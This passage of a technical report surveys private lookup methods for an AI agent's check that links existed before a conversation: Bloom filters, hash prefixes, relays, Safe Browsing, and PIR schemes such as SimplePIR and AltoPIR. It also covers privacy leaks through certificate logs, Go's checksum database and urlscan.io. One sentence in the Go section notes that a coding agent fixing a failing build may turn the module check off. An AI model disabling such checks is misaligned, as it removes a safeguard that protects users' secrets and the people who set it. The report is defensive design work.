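A private lookup hides from the record's keeper which item the agent is asking about, or who is asking. A local copy does this best but needs the most storage. Of the other three methods in the table, each gives more protection than the one before it but uses more resources.

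| Method | What the agent's software sends per lookup | What the record's keeper learns |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy or compressed filter | Nothing | Only that this computer once downloaded the record |
| Hash prefix | The first few bytes of the item's hash | Who is asking, and a short list of items it may be about |
| Hash prefix through a relay | The same bytes, encrypted, by way of another company | The short list, but not who is asking |
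| Private information retrieval | An encrypted query | Who is asking and when, but nothing about the item |

### Keeping a copy

If the agent's software downloads the record in advance, it can do every lookup without contacting anyone. A copy saved before the conversation also shows that its entries existed before the agent met them.

The obstacle is size. The 1.2 billion addresses that Khodayari and colleagues searched would take up about 38 GB if stored as 32-byte hashes, which would fit on a laptop. An index of 100 billion would take up 3.2 TB.

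A Bloom filter is a much smaller record that shows only whether an item is probably on a list. It starts as a row of m bits, all 0. To add an address, the software runs it through k hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test an address, the software checks that address's k positions. If any bit is 0, the address is definitely not on the list. If all are 1, the address is probably on it, but other entries may have set the same bits by chance.

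After n entries, a given bit is still 0 with probability of about e^(−kn/m). A new address passes by mistake if all k of its positions are 1, so the false-positive rate is

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With ten bits per entry and seven hash functions, the false-positive rate p is about 0.8%. With 20 bits and 14 functions, it is about one in 15,000. At 20 bits per entry, a filter for 1.2 billion addresses takes up 3 GB and one for 100 billion takes up 250 GB.

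A false positive on a known-bad list only raises an alarm or leads to a further check. Apple's *Filter and tunnel network traffic with NetworkExtension* describes a system that makes a further check, which lets apps on iOS 26 and macOS 26 block particular web addresses. The device first tests each address against a Bloom filter of blocked addresses. If there is no match, it opens the address at once; otherwise, it makes a private lookup on the app developer's server to see whether the address is actually blocked.

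With a list of items known to exist, a false positive admits an item that nobody has seen before, which could be an address with a secret in it. An agent could confirm each match with a second lookup, as Apple's system does, but the filter would save much less work than Apple's. Apple's filter checks addresses against a blocklist, and so few of the addresses people open are on it that the device can clear nearly all of them without a second lookup. An honest agent would need the second lookup for nearly every address, because most of the addresses it opens should be on a web index. It would usually be simpler to make the filter larger.

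The formula also assumes that nobody chose the address to pass the filter. Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023) warn in *One Server for the Price of Two* that anyone with a copy of a simple filter can find an item that passes without being on the list. To deal with this, they build many filters with different hash functions, and each client picks one at random. A list of full hashes doesn't have this problem.

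Local copies go out of date, but this matters less for existence checks than for blocklists. According to Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024), Chrome used to update its local list of unsafe sites every 30 to 60 minutes, while most unsafe sites lasted less than ten minutes. An outdated blocklist lets new threats through, whereas an outdated list of known addresses only causes false alarms about pages newer than the list.

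### Sending part of a hash

When the record is too large to copy, the software can send only part of the item's hash to the keeper. Google's *Local Database* gives the hash of the address a.example.com/, which begins with the four bytes 291bc542. The software would send those four bytes and withhold the other 28. The server would return every full hash on its list that begins with those four bytes, and the software would check whether its own is among them.

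There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible four-byte prefixes. If the list has 100 billion addresses, each prefix matches about 23 of them on average. The server learns that the agent is probably asking about one of those 23, and its reply is only about 750 bytes. A three-byte prefix would match about 6,000 addresses, but the reply would grow to 190 KB.

An average of 23 candidates overstates the protection, because one may be a famous page and the rest obscure. The server's operator can also test a guess. An operator who suspects that the web address contains a particular person's email address can hash the guessed web address and check whether the prefix matches. A match is strong evidence, since a wrong guess would match only once in about 4.3 billion tries.

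### Hiding who is asking

Oblivious HTTP is an internet standard that puts a second company between the person asking and the record's keeper. The agent's software encrypts the prefix with the keeper's public key and sends it to a relay run by the second company. The relay removes the sender's network address and forwards the request. The keeper decrypts the prefix, looks it up, and sends an encrypted answer back through the relay.

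The relay can identify the sender but can't read the question. It passes the question to the keeper, which can read it but can't identify the sender. This works only if the two companies running them don't combine their information. For Chrome's checks, Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, runs the relay and Google runs the server. In Apple's system, Apple runs the relay and the app's developer runs the server.

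A server that can't identify its visitors has trouble turning away abusive ones. Apple addresses this with a scheme called Privacy Pass. Each device proves once that it is genuine, receives a supply of anonymous tokens, and uses one for each lookup. The server can check that a token is valid but can't tell which device received it.

*Gyokuro* doesn't count relays as private, because the server still receives every query and may be able to link several of them to one person. If an agent looks up pages about a rare illness, a small town and a particular employer within a minute, removing the network address may not be enough.

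### Google Safe Browsing

Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites, is the closest thing to a private prior-existence check that ordinary people already use. Version 5 combines a local copy with hash prefixes, and Chrome adds a relay. Google's *Real Time Mode* sets out what the browser or other client does with each address:

1. It makes a list of expressions from the address, such as the full address, the folder it is in and the domain alone, and hashes each one.
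2. It looks for these hashes in the Global Cache, a downloaded list of sites that are probably harmless. If it finds any of them, it skips the remaining steps and checks only its local list of threats.
3. Otherwise it cuts each hash to four bytes, and sets aside any prefix for which it still has a recent answer.
4. It sends the remaining prefixes to the server. It may add random ones as decoys, up to a total of 30 per request.
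5. The server returns the full hashes of all known threats that begin with those prefixes.
6. If one of them matches a hash from step 1, the address is unsafe. If none does, the client treats it as safe.

Earlier versions allowed any address that wasn't on the local list of threats. Version 5 checks with the server by default, except for addresses on a list of known sites. This is partly a known-existing rule, because it gives unfamiliar addresses more scrutiny than familiar ones.

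However, an agent can't use the Global Cache to check whether an address is old. An address matches if any of its expressions is in the cache, so if the cache lists a whole site, every address on that site matches, including one that an agent has just composed from a user's secrets. A prior-existence check would have to look up only the hash of the full address.

The two kinds of check also need to handle failures differently. If Chrome can't reach the server, it falls back on the local list. Under Google's *Local List Mode*, the client then contacts the server only about addresses that match a prefix on that list, and treats them as safe if that request also fails. This is reasonable for a browser, because a network fault would otherwise block many harmless pages. An agent would have to treat a failed lookup as a failed check, or an attacker could bypass the check by disrupting the connection.

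In 2024 Google was also preparing to let a page load while the check was still running. A late warning about a phishing page can still stop somebody from typing in a password. But if a link contains private data, requesting the page leaks that data, so an agent has to wait for the answer before opening the link. If the lookup goes to a server, this wait makes every link take slightly longer to open.

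### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client fetch one record from a server without the server learning which one. It relies on a type of encryption that lets the server add encrypted numbers together and multiply them by unencrypted numbers, without being able to read the encrypted ones.

Kim (2026), in *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators*, explains the idea with a database of four records. Suppose they are the numbers 5, 8, 3 and 6, and the client wants the second. Writing E(x) for an encryption of x, the lookup goes like this:

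1. The client encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 0 and 0 separately and sends them. Encryption adds fresh randomness each time, so the server can't tell the 1 from the 0s, or even see that three of the numbers are equal.
2. The server multiplies each encrypted number by the record in the same position and adds up the results: 5·E(0) + 8·E(1) + 3·E(0) + 6·E(0) = E(8).
3. The client decrypts the sum and gets 8.

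In private information retrieval (PIR), the server does the same work whichever record the client requests. Skipping a record would reveal that the client hadn't requested it, so each lookup normally requires reading the entire database, which makes PIR computationally demanding.

With a million records, sending one encrypted number per record would be wasteful. Henzinger and colleagues use an older method that arranges the records in a square. If the top row holds 5 and 8 and the bottom row holds 3 and 6, a client looking up the 8 encrypts 0 and 1 to select the second column. The server applies these encrypted numbers to each row and returns E(8) and E(6), and the client keeps the 8. For a million records, the client sends about a thousand encrypted numbers and receives about a thousand back.

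Their system, SimplePIR, encrypts a number μ as

c = a·s + e + Δμ

where a is a public list of random numbers, s is a secret list of the same length, e is a small random error, and Δ is a large fixed number. All the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like a clock. Someone who knows s can subtract a·s and round to the nearest multiple of Δ, which removes the error and leaves μ. To anyone else, c should look random. This is the learning-with-errors assumption, on which much recent cryptography depends.

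Adding two encrypted numbers adds their contents and their errors, so the result still decrypts correctly if the total error is less than half of Δ. If the client's whole query is As + e + Δu, where u is the row of 0s and a single 1, and the database is a table D, the server computes

D(As + e + Δu) = (DA)s + De + ΔDu

The last term contains the answer. DA takes the most computation, but it doesn't depend on the client or the question, so the server can compute it once for everyone. Each client downloads DA in advance as a "hint" and uses it to remove the term (DA)s.

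With the hint in place, one processor core can search about 10 GB a second, close to the speed at which it can read memory. But for a 1 GB database the hint is 121 MB, and the client needs a new one whenever the database changes. Each query then transfers another 242 KB.

Later designs reduce the burden on the client. *ZipPIR* (Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum, 2026) avoids the large download by having the server store less than 200 KB for each client, and it still searches a 1 GB database at 3 GB a second. The paper compares this with Piano, a scheme that reads only a small part of the database for each lookup. Piano first has to send the entire database through the client, which keeps a 66 MB summary. A client with 1 GB of free storage could instead save the whole database and look up entries locally.

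Some records are also far more popular than others. *Distributional Private Information Retrieval* (Lehmkuhl, Henzinger and Corrigan-Gibbs, 2025) uses this to cut the server's computation by a factor of 5 to 77 on two real patterns of demand. The scheme is just as private as before but returns the requested record less reliably. An agent would have to treat a missing answer as a failed check, which would cause extra false alarms, probably mostly for unpopular pages.

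### AltoPIR

Kim's own system, AltoPIR, is among the fastest that run on an ordinary server. While the server works on one group of queries, it collects new ones from other clients, then answers them all together in its next pass through the database, without waiting for a timer or a full batch. Each client still uses its own key, so combining the queries reveals nothing new.

Sharing each pass reduces how much the server reads, but not how much arithmetic it does. To speed up the arithmetic, AltoPIR uses units in recent Intel server processors that multiply small tables of numbers very quickly. These units accept only single bytes, so AltoPIR splits each encrypted number into four bytes, multiplies them separately and combines the results. For example, 258 is 2 + 1 × 256. Multiplying the 2 and the 1 by 3 gives 6 and 3, and 6 + 3 × 256 is 774, which is 258 × 3.

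Kim tested it with 16 processor cores and compared it with ReinsPIRe, the fastest earlier system that needs no hint on the client and runs on ordinary processors:

| Database | Size | Lookups compared with ReinsPIRe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million phishing links and domains | 64 MB | 16 times as many |
| General records of 32 KB | 1 GB | 24 times as many (2,013 queries a second) |
| General records of 32 KB | 8 GB | 43 times as many (492 queries a second) |
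| 2.07 billion hashes of leaked passwords | 11 GB | 36 times as many |

On the 1 GB database, a client sends 192 KB and receives 112 KB for each query. A single query takes the server about 14 milliseconds. A graphics processor running a similar scheme answered three to five times as many queries, but only for databases that fitted into its 24 GB of memory, whereas AltoPIR's largest test used 64 GB.

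The phishing test resembles the lookup an agent would make. The database has 16,384 buckets of 4 KB, and the hash of a link determines its bucket. The client sends six requests per link, to cover the link, its host and the wider domains above it. If a link needs fewer, the client adds random requests so that the number sent doesn't reveal anything about the link. A prior-existence check would need only one request, for the full address.

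Changing one record takes 2.6 seconds on both the 1 GB and the 8 GB database. Most of that time is fixed overhead, so changing 64 records takes only about a second longer. The server keeps answering from the old version during the update, and clients don't have to download anything.

### From a phishing list to a web index

The password test is large enough to compare with a public crawl, since it had more entries than the 1.2 billion addresses in Khodayari and colleagues' search. The phishing list, with 1.1 million entries, is far smaller than a web index. At the same rate of about 5.7 bytes per entry, the 1.2 billion addresses would take up less than 8 GB, so a single server could probably answer about 500 private lookups a second, enough for ten tasks a second if each task involves 50 links.

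The amount of data each client sends is a bigger problem. An AltoPIR query contains four bytes for every record in the database, plus 64 KB of keys, so Kim gives a query size of 192 KB for 32,768 records. For an 8 GB database with records of the same size, each query would be slightly over 1 MB, and a task with 50 links would send more than 50 MB. After about 60 such tasks, the agent would have sent 3 GB, the size of the filter. For a database of this size, most people would do better to download the filter.

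An index of 100 billion addresses would need about 570 GB, more than eight times the largest database Kim tested. If speed fell in proportion to size, a server with enough memory would answer about seven lookups a second, and each query would be about 70 MB. Larger records would shorten the query but lengthen the reply. The keeper could divide the work among many servers, but this wouldn't reduce what the client must send. Kim tests none of this, and no one appears to have demonstrated private lookups against a full web index.

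Updates look more manageable. New addresses have effectively random hashes, so a day's crawling would change nearly every bucket and the server would have to rebuild everything. Rebuilding 8 GB takes 89 seconds, which is short enough to do every night. With nightly rebuilds, the check would reject pages that appeared today, but a cautious check does that anyway.

Kim assumes that the server is curious but follows the protocol. Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues point out in *Authenticated private information retrieval* that many PIR schemes hide the query without ensuring that the answer is authentic. A dishonest or faulty server could return a bucket containing an address that was never on the record. If the record were a transparency log, the client could privately fetch an inclusion proof and check it against a witnessed checkpoint, though the proofs would take up far more space than short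 hashes.

### Auditing certificates in private

Chrome already combines transparency logs with private lookups in the audits described earlier, which help Google check that certificate logs include the certificates they should. It is difficult to do this without revealing which sites the user visits.

In *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, DeBlasio (2021) announced a plan to extend the audits from users who had opted in to everyone who hadn't turned off Safe Browsing, using a more private method. Chrome picks one of a certificate's signed timestamps (SCTs) at random and ignores it if it is on a local list of 1,024 popular ones. Otherwise, it sends Google the first 20 bits of the SCT's hash and receives about 1,000 matching entries. If its own SCT isn't among them, Chrome sends Google a full report, up to a limit of three per user.

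*Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024) began a discussion in which Chrome's Chris Thompson says that the browser samples one connection in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker who used a false certificate a thousand times would have less than a 10% chance of exposure. DeBlasio agrees that the audits aren't effective against targeted attacks. They do catch careless log operators, and had recently found that a log called Sabre had failed to add entries on time, as promised. DeBlasio also accepts Lehmkuhl's point that accounting for website popularity often narrows the 1,000 candidates to about two, but considers the privacy loss small because Chrome makes these queries so rarely.

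Henzinger and colleagues designed a fully private alternative for the roughly five billion SCTs then active. The auditor builds 768 Bloom filters, each with its own single hash function and eight bits per SCT. The client picks one filter at random and downloads a 16 MB hint for it once a week. To audit an SCT, the client uses PIR to read one bit of that filter without the auditor learning which bit.

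An SCT that is missing from the logs may still pass this test up to half the time, so the scheme audits twice as many connections to compensate. At a detection rate of one in 1,000, it uses an average of 1.5 KB per connection, compared with 240 bytes for the prefix method. The error rate matters little for browsers, because thousands of them may see the same bad SCT and only one has to detect it. An agent can't rely on others to catch what it misses, so a check that admitted half of all new addresses would be nearly useless to it.

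According to a 2024 set of slides on Transparency.dev, a PIR scheme for this job should require no separate preparation for each client and should incorporate database changes in under ten minutes. Combining a day's audits into one would be acceptable. AltoPIR appears to meet the first two requirements at the sizes Kim tested, but Kim didn't try it on certificates. DeBlasio thinks PIR would add little unless it let browsers check enough certificates to catch a single false one, which would take far more lookups than Chrome makes now.

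*Gyokuro* lets a client check for an item without sending any query about it. It runs a program in a protected area of the server's processor, which even the server's owner shouldn't be able to tamper with. When an item arrives, the program signs a receipt that includes the current value of a counter. It raises the counter by one after sending a full batch of items to the database. A client who later receives the item and its receipt asks only for the counter's present value. If that is higher than the value on the receipt, the program has sent the item to the database. The client then compares the program's summary of the whole database with one from an independent monitor to check that nobody has removed anything.

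Every client sends the same request whichever item it is looking up, so the request reveals nothing about the item. A test takes about 7 milliseconds regardless of the database's size, and one core can handle about 1,400 a second. The weakness is the hardware. Researchers regularly find flaws in such protected areas, though most of these flaws expose secrets and few let anyone change what the program does.

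This method suits items that come with a receipt, as certificates do. An agent could also save the signed counter before a conversation and require any receipt to have a lower number. Similarly, an installer can check the inclusion proof attached to a package attestation without contacting the log, although the download still reveals the package to the registry. An ordinary web address has no receipt, so the agent has to keep a list of addresses or ask someone who keeps one.

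## What the lookups and the public records give away

When an agent looks up an item in a record that somebody else keeps, the keeper learns something from the lookup. If the record is public, or if the lookup adds an entry to it, strangers can learn something too. If the item passes the check, the agent usually opens it, so the site's owner learns that somebody has arrived.

### What a few prefixes tell the keeper

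Safe Browsing clients sent hash prefixes to Google for years before version 5 added a relay. Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015) studied version 3 in *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing*. In that version, the browser kept a local list of four-byte hash prefixes of dangerous addresses and contacted Google only when an address's hash matched one. Google told Chrome users that it "cannot determine the real URL from this information".

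The researchers largely agreed about single prefixes. Google had reported knowing of 60 trillion addresses in 2013, and the researchers calculated that up to 14,757 would share a prefix. Domain names are much easier to identify, because there were only 271 million and at most three would share a prefix. But a prefix alone doesn't reveal to the server whether it stands for a whole domain or one page.

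Most of this protection disappears with two prefixes. The browser hashes several parts of each address, so one page can produce several matches. The researchers' example is a conference's call for papers, at petsymposium.org/2016/cfp.php. The full address has the prefix e70ee6d1 and the domain has 33a02ef5. The probability that an unrelated address would produce the same pair is 1 in 2^64. The only other realistic candidates would be addresses on the same site that contain this one, and the site had none.

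To measure how often this happens, Gerbet and colleagues examined a million popular domains and a million random ones from Common Crawl's April 2015 release. They found no such alternatives for any page on about 60% of the popular domains and 56% of the random ones, so two prefixes were enough to identify any page on those domains. Small sites partly explain the 56% figure, since 61% of the random domains had only one page in the crawl.

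Version 3 sent two prefixes only if both were on the local list, so a keeper who wanted to track visitors to a page could add that page's prefixes to the list. The researchers looked for signs of this and found 27 addresses from popular sites that each matched two prefixes in Google's lists. They found 1,352 such addresses using the lists of Yandex, a Russian company with a copy of the service. Almost all the prefixes on one Yandex phishing list also had no corresponding full hash. Errors or deliberate noise could explain this, and the researchers don't claim that either company was tracking anyone. But users couldn't check why a prefix was on the list.

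The keeper could also link requests from the same browser over time, because browsers sent a cookie with each one. Somebody who looked up the call for papers and then the conference's submission page was probably about to submit a paper. Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019) likewise argues that Google could recover people's browsing without much difficulty, even though thousands of addresses share each prefix.

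### What the relay changed

Google says that with Chrome's version 5 relay, its server can no longer connect one user's checks to each other. This removes the cookie problem, as long as the relay's operator doesn't share what it sees.

The relay doesn't change what is inside a request. In real-time mode, the browser sends prefixes for the parts of any unfamiliar address, whether or not they are on a threat list. By the reasoning of Gerbet and colleagues, one request could often identify the page without anyone first tampering with a list. This is an inference from the two designs, since their study covers only the older one. Random decoy prefixes probably don't help much, because they are very unlikely to form a second plausible combination. Google might know that somebody had opened the page, but not who.

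The relay is optional for other software. Google also offers developers a simpler search method that sends Google the whole address. If an agent's developer chose that method, Google would receive every address the agent checked, including any that contained the user's secrets.

A prior-existence check would send only one prefix per address, so the keeper would need several lookups from the same task to narrow the candidates in this way.

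### Passwords behind a prefix

Some of the candidates that share a prefix are far more common than others, which helps a keeper guess which one was looked up. *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019) measured this advantage for services that tell people whether a password has appeared in a data breach. One such service, HaveIBeenPwned, receives the first 20 bits of the password's hash and returns the matching entries.

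The researchers simulated a dishonest keeper who knows a person's username, has seen the prefix, and tries to log in to that person's account elsewhere. The keeper guesses passwords with that prefix in order, starting with the most common. The table shows the percentage of accounts this would open for people with no earlier password in the leaked data.

| What the keeper receives | One guess | 1,000 guesses |
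|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| 16-bit prefix | 17.9 | 59.7 |
| 20-bit prefix | 32.9 | 71.1 |
| Group number in the researchers' own scheme | 0.7 | 8.0 |

With the 20-bit prefix, a thousand guesses succeed about twelve times as often as without it. People whose other passwords had already leaked had passwords that were easier to guess even without the prefix, and the prefix raised the keeper's success rate with them from 56% to 83%.

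These figures assume that the keeper can match each query to a username. Li and colleagues call this a cautious assumption, though a network address or request time might be enough for a match. A website would normally lock an account long before the thousandth guess, so the figures for one guess may matter more.

Their own scheme puts common passwords into many groups and rare ones into few, so the group number reveals little about which password somebody has. It transfers 558 KB per check, compared with 32 KB for the 20-bit prefix. For services that check a username and password together, they recommend choosing the group from the username alone, so the keeper learns nothing new about the password.

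No comparable figures are at hand for web addresses, but popularity should help the keeper there too, as it does in Chrome's certificate audits.

### The names of private modules

To check a new module, the go command sends Go's checksum database the module's full path and version, rather than only a prefix. A private module's path can itself be confidential, as in Cox and Valsorda's invented example, secret-machine.rsc.io/private/secret-plan.

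The database then tries to find the module by looking up the network address of secret-machine.rsc.io and, if there is one, requesting the longer address from that machine. By the time this fails, the name has already travelled over the network, and the operators of other systems may have seen it. According to Go's FAQ, nobody publishes failed requests, and the only trace is in Google's internal logs.

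A failed lookup also stops the build, so a developer who has forgotten to mark a module as private soon finds out, but by then the module's name has already been sent to the database. In one report on Go's issue tracker, a developer had configured the go command not to use Google's module mirror, but it still looked up a private module in the database, and the build failed. The build succeeded once the developer had listed the organisation's modules in the `GOPRIVATE` setting.

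Developers can instead turn the database off. The go command then accepts any module it doesn't recognise, and Hockman writes in the command's documentation that this gives up the guarantee of "verified repeatable downloads". `GOPRIVATE` skips the check only for modules that match its patterns, but a careless pattern can cover too many. One that matched everything on GitHub, for instance, would exempt most of the public modules an agent is likely to install.

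As with pnpm's list of exceptions, only people should be able to change these settings, because a coding agent told to fix a failing build may turn the check off.

Cox and Valsorda considered having the go command send a hash of the module path. The database could match the hashes of modules it already held, and lookups would reveal much less about private ones. But somebody would first have to send the database the plain path of each new public module, and they left the idea for later in their 2019 design. They rejected shortened hashes because the database would have had to look up the requested version for every module whose hash had the same prefix, and the popular modules would have been easy to pick out anyway.

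Their complete solution is to keep a local copy of the log. They estimated that Go had about three million module versions, which would take up 600 MB at 200 bytes each, and that even 100 million would take up only 20 GB. Because the log is append-only, updating the copy only requires downloading the new entries. This is a lot of data for one developer but not for a company, which could answer all its agents' lookups from one copy.

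### Names in the certificate logs

The database's operator learns a private module's name by accident, whereas certificate logs are meant to be public, and anyone can read the site names in them.

Many companies give internal systems, customers or users their own subdomains, and each may need a certificate. Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched a collection of nearly all known certificates, most of it available from the logs. They found:

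- more than 130,000 usernames from seven websites
- 5,861 email addresses from an IBM database service, 2,646 of them belonging to IBM itself
- over 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security product
- a certificate that mentioned Samsung televisions eight months before the media company Discovery released its app for them

When a site obtains a certificate for each new user, its competitors can count the certificates by date and see how fast it is growing.

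Strangers read the logs. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) describes a test in which scanners began probing newly logged sites within minutes. APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023) describes a later experiment in which researchers set up websites with random names and logged the certificates of only half of them. Over IPv6, the logged sites received over 2,700 packets and the others received none. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, has far too many addresses to try one by one, so the scanners almost certainly got the names from the logs.

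The same researchers found that sites with expired certificates were more likely to run software with known flaws. One flaw in the Apache web server was present on 69% of them, compared with 49% of sites with valid certificates. An attacker can therefore use the logs to find neglected sites. The researchers still think the logs do more good than harm, partly because the extra scanning was never heavy enough to overload a server.

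A site's owner can keep a subdomain's name out of the logs with a wildcard certificate, which covers every subdomain at one level without naming any. If a coding agent names a test site after a client or an unannounced product and requests an ordinary certificate, the name becomes public before anyone has shared the link.

### Developers and repositories in Sigstore

Sigstore's log shows who signed what, so developers can check whether anyone else has signed under their email address. It also lets strangers follow a developer's work. Sigstore acknowledges that its log, like certificate logs, can leak sensitive information, and discusses letting people prove only part of their identity, such as that they are on a list of known maintainers.

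For packages built by an automated workflow, the log entry names the source repository. npm's rule against provenance from private repositories also keeps their names out of new entries. The rule took effect on 25 July 2023, according to GitHub's *Publishing with npm provenance from private source repositories is no longer supported* (2023), and it can't remove names logged before then.

### Private links on urlscan.io

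The private links on urlscan.io mentioned at the start became public because the service treated each security tool's query about a link as a submission.

In February 2022, GitHub told some users that an automated process had shared their usernames and the names of private repositories with urlscan.io, according to The Hacker News' *Experts Find URLScan Security Scanner Inadvertently Leaks Sensitive URLs and Data* (2022). Positive Security investigated after that notice and wrote to many of the people whose addresses it found in the records. The only organisation that replied had sent an employee a link to a work contract, and its own security software had submitted the link as a public scan.

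The exposure also put accounts at risk. PortSwigger reports that an attacker could have requested a password reset for somebody whose mail went through such a tool and used the reset link from the public record. Positive Security reported its findings in July 2022, and urlscan.io released a new version that month with clearer privacy settings. urlscan.io also contacted customers who submitted many public scans and began reviewing the software that connected to its service.

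*Scan Visibility Best Practices*, which urlscan.io published in 2022, describes three kinds of scan. Public scans are open to anyone, unlisted ones only to vetted researchers and companies, and private ones only to the customer and its team. It encourages customers to use the first two where possible, because other people can't learn about a threat from a private scan. An agent should use private scans by default, because it seldom knows whether a link from the user's mailbox gives access to something. It should have the user's permission before submitting such a link where others can see it.

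### Taking a disclosure back

After the exposure, urlscan.io could delete the scans. Anyone can now report a scan for immediate removal, and the company can delete all scans that match a pattern. Deleting a scan keeps new visitors from finding the link there, but people who had already copied the link still have it.

The operator of an append-only log can't hide an entry that a maintainer regrets. The same property stops an attacker who publishes a malicious version from hiding the entry from the package's maintainers afterwards, as Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out.

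In principle, an operator could erase an entry's text and keep its hash. The other proofs would still work, because they need only hashes. But nobody could then check what the entry had contained, so an operator allowed to do this could also conceal a bad entry. Monitors would still have their own copies, as they do when certificate log operators retire a whole log. Roberts and Levin found usernames from sites that had already gone offline.

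Deleting the original doesn't help. When a module disappears from Go's mirror, its checksum stays in the database, along with its path.

It is easier to leave the sensitive part out of the public record. Roberts and Levin describe a proposal for certificates that uses a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the subdomain without revealing it. The site later gives visitors what they need to confirm the match. A plain hash of the name would not be enough, because names of people and companies are easy to guess. Even with a commitment, the date of the entry would remain public, so competitors could still count new users.

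### What the visited site sees

An agent can check an address with private information retrieval without the keeper learning anything about it. This stops the keeper from building up a history of the agent's reading. But if the address passes and the agent opens the page, the site's server still receives an ordinary request, with the full address, the time and the network address of the computer that sent it.

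Privacy matters more for lookups that fail. If an address contains a secret and the agent never opens that address, the lookup is the only message that could reveal the secret.

This protection fails if the keeper visits the addresses that people look up. Go's database does this when it has no record of a module, and urlscan.io does it with every submission. If the keeper of a web index did the same, the site's owner would receive the secret from the keeper instead of from the agent. A safe index has to return "not found" without contacting the site.

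Timing is harder to hide. Even if lookups perfectly hide what is being checked, the record's keeper can see when queries arrive and how many arrive together. Forty lookups in a minute suggest that somebody has started a research task, and weeks of these timings would show when that person works. If the lookups go through a relay, its operator sees this pattern along with the user's network address. The points in this paragraph are inferred from how lookups work, not measured.

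If the keeper also runs a popular website, it could compare its lookup records with the site's visit records. A lookup at 10:04:07 and a visit from the same network address a second later probably concern the same page, even though the lookup didn't name it. If the agent stores recent answers, it sends fewer queries, but a query then means that the agent hasn't checked that page lately.

The agent's software could hide the number of lookups by always sending the same number per task, adding random ones to make up the difference. With prefixes, this would add little traffic. At the 192 KB per query that Kim reports for a 1 GB database, going from 50 lookups to 100 would add almost 10 MB per task. Sending lookups at fixed intervals would hide their timing, but the agent would have to wait for a scheduled lookup before opening each page. An agent that checks a local copy needs neither measure.

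### Many lookups from one task

The published studies concern people who browse or log in. An agent may instead check dozens of addresses in a few minutes, all related to one request from one user. A keeper who can link those lookups has much more information than the two conference pages in Gerbet and colleagues' study provide.

In the earlier example, a record holds 100 billion addresses, with about 23 behind each four-byte prefix. If an agent looks up two pages on the same site, and the keeper knows that the lookups belong together, the keeper has 23 × 23 = 529 possible pairs to consider. If two unrelated addresses had one chance in 10,000 of being on the same site, the chance that any wrong pair shared a site would be only about 5%. The keeper could therefore usually identify both pages by finding the pair that shares a site. Very large sites would make wrong matches more common, but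 further lookups from the same task would help to rule them out.

A relay helps only if the lookups arrive separately and among many others. Chrome has a huge number of users to supply those other lookups. A new index that served a few thousand agents might receive so few queries at night that all those in one minute came from the same task. The keeper could also link lookups if software sent a page's links for checking in a single request.

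What a lookup reveals, and to whom, also varies with where the agent runs. A private lookup would add no privacy to ChatGPT's link check, because OpenAI already has the conversation. Privacy there depends on how long OpenAI keeps its record of the lookups and who on its staff can read it.

If an AI company's servers consult an outside record instead, the record's keeper sees the company's network address rather than each user's, and many users' queries arrive mixed together. Li and colleagues point out the same benefit when a website checks passwords for its users. The company acts much like a relay, except that it can also read the queries. If it sends a separate customer number with each query, the keeper can still tell which queries came from the same customer.

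When an agent runs on the user's own computer, its lookups come from the user's network address, and the record's keeper may be a company that otherwise knows nothing about the conversation. Coding agents often run this way, and the names they look up can include an employer's unreleased projects. These agents benefit most from a local copy of the record, and an employer can easily store one the size of Go's.
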